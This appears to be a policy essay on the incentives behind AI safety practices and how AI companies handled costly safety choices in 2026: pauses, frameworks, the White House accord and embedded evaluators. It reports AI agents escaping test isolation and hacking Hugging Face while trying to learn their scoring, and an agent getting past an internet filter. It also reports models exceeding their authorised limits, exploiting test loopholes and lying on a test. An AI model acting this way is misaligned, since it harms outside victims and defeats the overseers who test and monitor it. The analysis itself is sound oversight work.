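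Restricted release costs the developer whatever the excluded customers would have paid, but this loss may be small if most of them can buy a safeguarded version that lacks only the restricted capabilities. Software companies often sell a stronger product to selected large buyers already. Partners in the restricted-access program include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the payments company FIS has used it to test models against its own systems. Restricted release therefore strengthens the developer's ties to important customers. It also reduces the risk that criminals will use the unrestricted version in a major attack, which could expose the developer to lawsuits and new laws.

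Restricting a model's skill benefits the public only while that skill is scarce. When Anthropic investigated the report that had led to the export controls, it found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a rival developer, could identify the same software flaws. If anyone can get the skill elsewhere, restricting it loses the developer sales and protects almost nobody. Once competitors catch up, the developer therefore has a commercial reason to lift the restriction, and may do so before the partners have finished their repairs.

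### Tests for rare catastrophic capabilities

Before release, a developer can test whether its model could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. These tests mostly protect people who aren't the developer's customers, and a customer who wants help with spreadsheets has no reason to ask about them.

A test can also cost the developer more than the price of running it. Suppose it costs $5 million to run and has a 10 percent chance of revealing a danger that would require a $500 million delay. The developer's expected cost is then $55 million, of which $50 million comes from the possible delay. A developer that considers only its profits might prefer not to know about the danger, unless it expects to pay for the harm later or a government asks for the results.

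To argue that competition leads to neglect, Trout cites news reports from 2024 and 2025 that leading companies rushed such tests or finished them only after release. Current practice may differ. The tests have also become harder to do well. Bengio and colleagues warn that models more often recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a reliable result probably costs more than it used to.

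Developers gain more from tests of their safeguards than from tests of their models' capabilities, because safeguard tests find faults they can fix. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits American and British government testers with materially improving the security of the company's systems. The testers' search for flaws benefited both the company and the public.

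### Sharing findings with rivals

A developer that tells its rivals about a danger helps protect their users and the public, but may also help them compete. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments Web Archive* lists the company's membership in the Frontier Model Forum (an industry association) and its funding of outside tests as ways it shares what it learns. The list shows that Anthropic takes part, but not how much it shared that it would have preferred to keep secret.

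Sharing can benefit a company when it makes government decisions more predictable. After the export controls, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating jailbreaks, or ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The scale rates jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. Anthropic thought its own case had been minor, so it would have gained from a scale that officials accepted.

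Publishing a cheaper filter may also be in a developer's interest, because its safety tax falls if its rivals filter too. This argument applies to finished methods that are cheap to adopt. It gives a developer little reason to reveal that its newest model has a dangerous skill, since disclosure might delay the model's release and let rivals learn what is possible.

### Research on systems not yet built

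Trout distinguishes between improving existing methods, such as training on human feedback, and looking for new ways to build AI systems that are safe by design. Developers do a lot of work on existing methods because it improves the models they sell now. The search for new designs may produce nothing for years, and rivals can copy any that work. He cites OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which he describes as the company's only team working on how to control future superhuman systems.

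He also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the question also mentioned everyday problems such as biased decisions, about the same share wanted a higher priority, but fewer chose "much more." He takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The survey measured opinions, not spending, so it is only weak evidence about companies.

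Even speculative research has some advertising value. Anthropic's *Safety and Security info sheet*, written for business customers, mentions its research on advanced AI systems that might learn to hide their intentions, and warns that such a system could withhold critical information from a company. A developer can get this benefit by being known for studying the problem, even if it doesn't solve it.

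### Delay

Delaying a model's release gives the developer time to test it and repair its safeguards, and gives everyone else time to prepare. Much of the benefit goes to people who have no dealings with the developer, but the developer immediately loses sales and may lose its lead.

Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion of profit a month and stay ahead of its rivals for four months. A six-week delay would cost the developer $1.5 billion if it lost six weeks of sales but still had a four-month lead after release. If rivals keep to their own schedules, the delay also shortens the lead by more than a third, and customers who switch in the meantime may not come back.

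Investors add to the pressure. They valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and Anthropic at about 30 times, according to Trout's rough figures from 2025. Most of that value depended on future growth, so a company that fell behind could lose its investors long before a rare disaster cost it any money. A short delay can still make commercial sense if it prevents an embarrassing recall, as it might have with GPT-4o. A long delay to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people is the hardest practice to justify to shareholders, so the pauses of 2026 are an important test.

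### Whether safety is a selling point

Business customers do pay attention to some kinds of safety. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) surveyed 3,003 American managers in July 2026 about how they choose AI products. At companies with at least 5,000 employees, they were more likely to call accuracy and safety-related factors very important than cost:

| Factor | Called it very important |
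|---|---|
| Accuracy and quality | 78% |
| Security, privacy and data handling | 75% |
| Legal, risk and compliance requirements | 73% |
| Total cost | 52% |

Security seems to affect what large companies buy as well as what they say they value. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI products in the past year, 48 percent gave security or privacy as a major reason and 22 percent gave lower cost. In a separate survey by the research firm Futurum, 51 percent of respondents chose data handling and privacy as a top criterion and 45 percent chose price. Suppliers also risk losing large customers, as Morning Consult found that 36 percent of the largest companies might replace a main AI platform within a year.

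VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's safety obsession became enterprise AI's killer feature* argues that safety has helped Anthropic win business. For example, the software company GitLab praised Claude for avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors." But the article itself calls this "safety language describing reliability outcomes." GitLab wanted a programming assistant that did its job, and would have wanted one even if it cared about nobody else.

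The surveys support this reply. Accuracy, privacy and legal compliance all protect the buyer. Neither survey included a question about whether managers would pay more for a model that was equally reliable for them but less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. Banks objected to data retention to protect their own clients' secrets, even though retention made it easier to catch people attacking someone else. A reputation for safety also doesn't by itself determine which AI products companies choose. Managers at 73 percent of the largest companies reported using or approving Microsoft's Copilot, compared with 20 percent for Claude, though Microsoft already sold software to most offices.

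If a law made companies that buy AI agents responsible for what those agents do to others, the safety of strangers would become part of the companies' own legal risk. British supermarkets, for example, began inspecting their suppliers after a law made them responsible for unsafe food. Without such a law, safety practices are a good selling point mainly when they protect the buyer.

### How the practices compare

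In the last column, "measured" means people outside the developer took the measurement, "reported" means the developer or its staff supplied the evidence, and "inferred" means the placement is based on reasoning about incentives.

| Practice | Mainly protects | Do customers notice? | Private return compared with cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Users | Yes | High | Reported |
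| Not faking success | Users | Often, but sometimes late | High if customers can detect it | Failure rates measured, return inferred |
| Not flattering users | Users | Not reliably | Negative at first, perhaps positive later | Early effect reported, later effect inferred |
| Weight security against criminals and rivals | The developer | No | High | Inferred |
| Weight security against states | Strangers | No | Low | Inferred |
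| Misuse filters | Strangers | Only wrongful refusals | Partial, higher if the model can't be sold without them | Computing cost reported, some refusals measured, return inferred |
| Monitoring of agents | Customers and strangers | Yes, through data retention | Partial | Customer demand reported, return inferred |
| Readable reasoning | The developer, users and strangers | Rarely | Partial | Usefulness reported, return inferred |
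| Restricted release | Anyone with vulnerable software | Yes, if excluded | Partial, while the skill is scarce | Inferred |
| Tests for catastrophic capabilities | Strangers | No | Low | Inferred |
| Sharing findings with rivals | Rivals' users and strangers | No | Low, except for attacks and cheap safeguards | Inferred |
| Research on future systems | Strangers | Rarely | Low | Inferred |
| Delay | Strangers | Yes, while they wait | Usually negative | Length of one avoided delay reported, return inferred |

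## What AI companies did in 2026 when safety was costly

In 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, but it and OpenAI then stopped some of their training anyway. OpenAI also kept a new model off the market. The most useful questions about each case are what the safety measure cost, who bore the harm, what outside pressure the company faced, and who could check what it did.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

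Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy named dangerous capabilities a model might reach and the precautions each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it couldn't take those precautions in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund, published by the research organization GovAI.

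On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong precautions, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

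Whether a pause by one company backfires depends partly on how many of its customers move to less careful rivals. Suppose two developers have the same number of customers, and the careful one adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a disaster while the careless one adds 3. Suppose also that each developer's risk grows in proportion to its number of customers. If the careful developer pauses and all its customers move to its rival, the total risk rises from 4 percent to 6 percent. If only a quarter of them move, it falls to 3.75 percent. The pause reduces the risk as long as fewer than a third of the customers switch. Anthropic's argument could therefore be right, but Anthropic also has a commercial reason to believe it, since it would lose customers by pausing.

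Anthropic mostly kept the safety commitments that benefit it most commercially and gave up those that benefit it less. It still promises to maintain its existing security, which is aimed mainly at criminals, regardless of what competitors do. It now includes RAND's security level 4, which should withstand routine operations by state hackers, only in its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also kept its filters against chemical and biological weapons. These fit the pattern less well because they mostly protect people other than Anthropic and its customers, though Anthropic had already built them and they had become cheap to run.

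The new policy also added some duties. Anthropic now publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it grades itself on. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also promises to make a serious effort to match any more effective precaution a rival takes, provided the cost is comparable.

People disagree about how much of a promise Anthropic broke. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any rival about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent precautions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In a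 reply to the post on the forum LessWrong, a reader wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the commitment broken.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and then warmed to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they would rather it be honest about its limits than make a promise it wouldn't keep. Karnofsky has said the old promise also created enormous pressure, invisible to outsiders, to conclude that a model lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding them could force a ruinous delay. He doesn't think the pressure made Anthropic's judgments unreasonable.

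Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to make any sacrifice to keep it. The policy says that the situation Anthropic fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen." No outsider had the power to object. By July 8, the company had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

### Frameworks that companies interpret for themselves

A company can also keep its safety framework but interpret it loosely. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases collected by the Midas Project, which tracks when AI companies change or violate their safety policies.

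In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework seemed to require safeguards against misbehavior by such a model. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

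The same month, Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which scored 84.6 percent on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked for them, Google pointed to its evaluations of the older model, then added that it had done further tests and found the update safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project suspected that the updated Deep Think had already been running on it.

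The clearest case came from xAI in August 2025. Its framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on one test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test, saying the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

None of these companies had to delay a product. xAI's rule was the only one with a numerical limit, and its case was the only one where an outsider could see at once that the model had failed. xAI still released the model, because nobody outside the company could enforce the limit.

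### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

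The attack harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack began on July 11, and OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

OpenAI wasn't the only developer with this problem. Infosecurity Magazine reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organizations' systems without permission. It says Meta has also disclosed an incident. Anadolu Agency reported that three of Anthropic's cases dated back as far as April, but that the company didn't disclose them until the end of July.

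Better isolation might have paid for itself. Suppose it would have cost $20 million and lowered the chance of a breakout by 5 percentage points, and a breakout costs the developer $500 million in delays, repairs and legal fees. The expected saving is $25 million, which exceeds the cost even if the developer ignores harm to victims. If figures like these are realistic, OpenAI overlooked a profitable precaution, much as chemical firms seem to have done before Responsible Care. OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments and significantly more spending on detecting misbehavior, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

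California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 and blamed a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI answered that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found. No court has yet ruled on either account.

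### Training pauses and a shelved model

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). By November, OpenAI was offering METR checkpoints, or saved copies of the model in training, from its largest run to date, which is probably the run it had delayed.

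Anthropic's pause was similar in length. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had withdrawn its promise to pause six months earlier.

OpenAI stopped more of its work in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in training had got past a filter on internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI ended that run, then paused all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models worked with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but gave no date.

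A few days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits. By late 2026 Gray Swan's safety tracker included a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap in OpenAI's releases was probably short.

If a new model would earn $1 billion of profit a month, a two-week pause would cost its developer almost $500 million. But the August pauses may have cost much less, because existing products stayed on sale and developers could use the time for other work. Shelving a finished model probably cost OpenAI more, because it had already paid to train the model.

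The companies reported these pauses themselves, and an outsider would have had trouble confirming that a training run had stopped. The shelved release is easier to verify, since anyone can see whether a company is selling a model.

### Why the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic may have stopped out of conscience, since no law or court order forced them to and the September 20 incident seems to have hurt nobody. But OpenAI paused after two months of public scrutiny, when another escape would have been far more damaging than the first.

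Business customers that give an AI agent access to their files don't want it to exceed its instructions, so GPT-6.1 Astra's fault would have made it a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that the company needed strong evidence of safety "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

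Fear of lawsuits may also have mattered, although California sued only after the pauses had begun. The state wants the court to order better monitoring and secure test environments, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would total $200,000. A court order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would cost the company much more.

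OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as The Business Times reported in August. Investors dislike unexplained dangers in a company they are about to buy into, but they also dislike slower growth, so the planned offering could have encouraged either caution or haste. It can't be the whole explanation, because Meta, whose shares have traded for years, also delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

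A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers could have influenced the pauses if the companies already knew about it. An official confirmed the investigation to Reuters only on September 30, after the pauses had begun, but Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

The threat of new federal law looks like a weaker explanation, because President Trump had rejected restrictions on AI by mid-September, before OpenAI's broadest pause. State laws and a future Congress could still have worried the companies.

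A company with any of these motives would have had reason to pause after the Hugging Face attack, so the pauses alone don't show which motive was behind them. Better evidence would come from cases where the motives lead to different behavior. A company moved by conscience would stop over a danger that no outsider knew about and no customer would notice. If the stock offering was the main reason, precautions would probably weaken once the shares were sold. If the reason was legal, the company would probably take more care with incidents that have an identifiable victim, and its lawyers would probably appear early in the internal discussions. The California lawsuit could make some of those discussions public.

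Self-interest may also explain the pauses, which let the companies fix a fault that threatened their own operations. A developer that can't contain its agents can't safely use them for its own research. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if a model worked perfectly for its owner and endangered only people outside the company.

### A call to slow down together

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first on its own. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

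Three days later, ETV Bharat reported, Mark Zuckerberg implied that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary and gave Meta's delay of Muse as an example of a company acting alone. The example supports his view for cases where a faulty model would hurt the company that released it. It is little evidence of what a company would do when a delay would mean losing its lead and would mostly protect other people, which is the case Amodei's proposal is meant for.

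The coordinated slowdown had made little visible progress by December, partly because of the antitrust risk. The pledge on evaluators progressed faster, and the White House soon included it in a wider agreement.

### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

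1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

According to National Law Review, the accord has no penalty and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It doesn't name an auditor, say who would qualify as one, or require anyone to publish audit results. The accord does say that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense.

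Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the executives "understand that they have to self-police." The reasoning is presumably that a serious accident could ruin the company that caused it and damage the others, so each has a reason to be careful and to watch its rivals. Nuclear utilities did something like this after Three Mile Island, but they had inspectors who visited every plant, chief executives who saw each other's grades, and a regulator that could shut down a reactor. The accord provides for regular meetings to develop standards but includes no way to punish a company that ignores them.

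Critics also doubt that the companies' stake is large enough. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it was crucial to ensure the companies' intentions match the public interest. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, said that because the public bears the costs, only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

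In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) argues that two developers could both satisfy the accord with audits of very different quality. She wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications and disclose their conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from such rules, but much the same criticism appears in National Law Review.

It is unclear whether the accord led companies to do anything they wouldn't have done otherwise. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord could still matter in court, because voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that didn't sign, as the law firm Arnold & Porter says in *What's In A Name?* (2026). A victim suing an AI developer for negligence could point out that six leading companies had endorsed outside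 audits.

The government's ability to check AI companies is also in question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the federal center for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to the White House. This may make it harder for the center to publish results the White House dislikes.

On December 3, officials met the companies and set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by January 31 as well. The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January who the auditors are, but they don't set a standard for how good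 an audit has to be.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic began carrying out its pledge within about five weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and details of a model's design.

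Most evaluators get less access to Anthropic than METR does. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of access, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish them.

Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would leave some things unreviewed, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his worry. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose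 work was often wrong or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones discloses that its parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI's own program began on November 16, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their terms differ a good deal.

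| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, and it can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
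| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behavior | Six weeks, with nothing published about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about these limits. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. But it takes no payment, and it will report which requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

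The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack had never been released. Assessors working under Transluce's terms could find a similar danger in such a model and be unable to tell the public.

Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agree that it is backing away from the pledge. They may hold a grudge, but one of them, Mikita Balesni, says he saw outside auditors haggling over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying the assessments support its commitments under the White House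 accord, which calls for much less than Altman did.

Neither company's program meets all the conditions that made audits honest in Gujarat. Both companies chose their own evaluators, and neither has arranged for a second team to repeat a random share of the work. But Anthropic gave up more control than OpenAI over what the evaluators can see and publish. Since METR works at both, its reports may eventually show how much that difference matters. Transluce's six weeks began in early December, so its report can't appear until 2027.

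### The law behind the promises

Several governments have turned voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 1, 2027. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI take on similar obligations. These laws mostly let companies write their own rules and check their own compliance.

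This gives a company a reason to promise less. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy the law. The document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding precautions to them. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stays voluntary, so Anthropic can change the promises in it without breaking the law, as it did in February.

SB 53's penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation. Gallagher cites revenue of nearly $20 billion a year for Anthropic, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. Such a fine wouldn't deter a developer from a profitable release, though the publicity might.

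California's case against OpenAI relies instead on older laws against public nuisance and unfair competition, which apply whatever a company has written in its framework. About half of the $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that California attracted in 2026 was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The state's dependence on the industry makes the lawsuit more surprising, and it is unclear how far California will push it.

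Gallagher proposes that someone other than the companies write the rules. A private expert body sets American accounting standards under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and she thinks AI could have something similar. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes supervised self-regulation, modeled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Each developer would have a seat on the new body's board, alongside independent directors approved by a public agency, and the industry would pay for staff at market wages. The body could require expert tests before a release. Mark acknowledges the danger that the companies would come to control it. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued against putting detailed standards into law for now, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to know what the standards should be.

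Congress has not settled the matter. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June and a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act. The White House's recommendations, published in March, would override state AI laws without requiring developers to have a safety framework or to let outsiders verify it.
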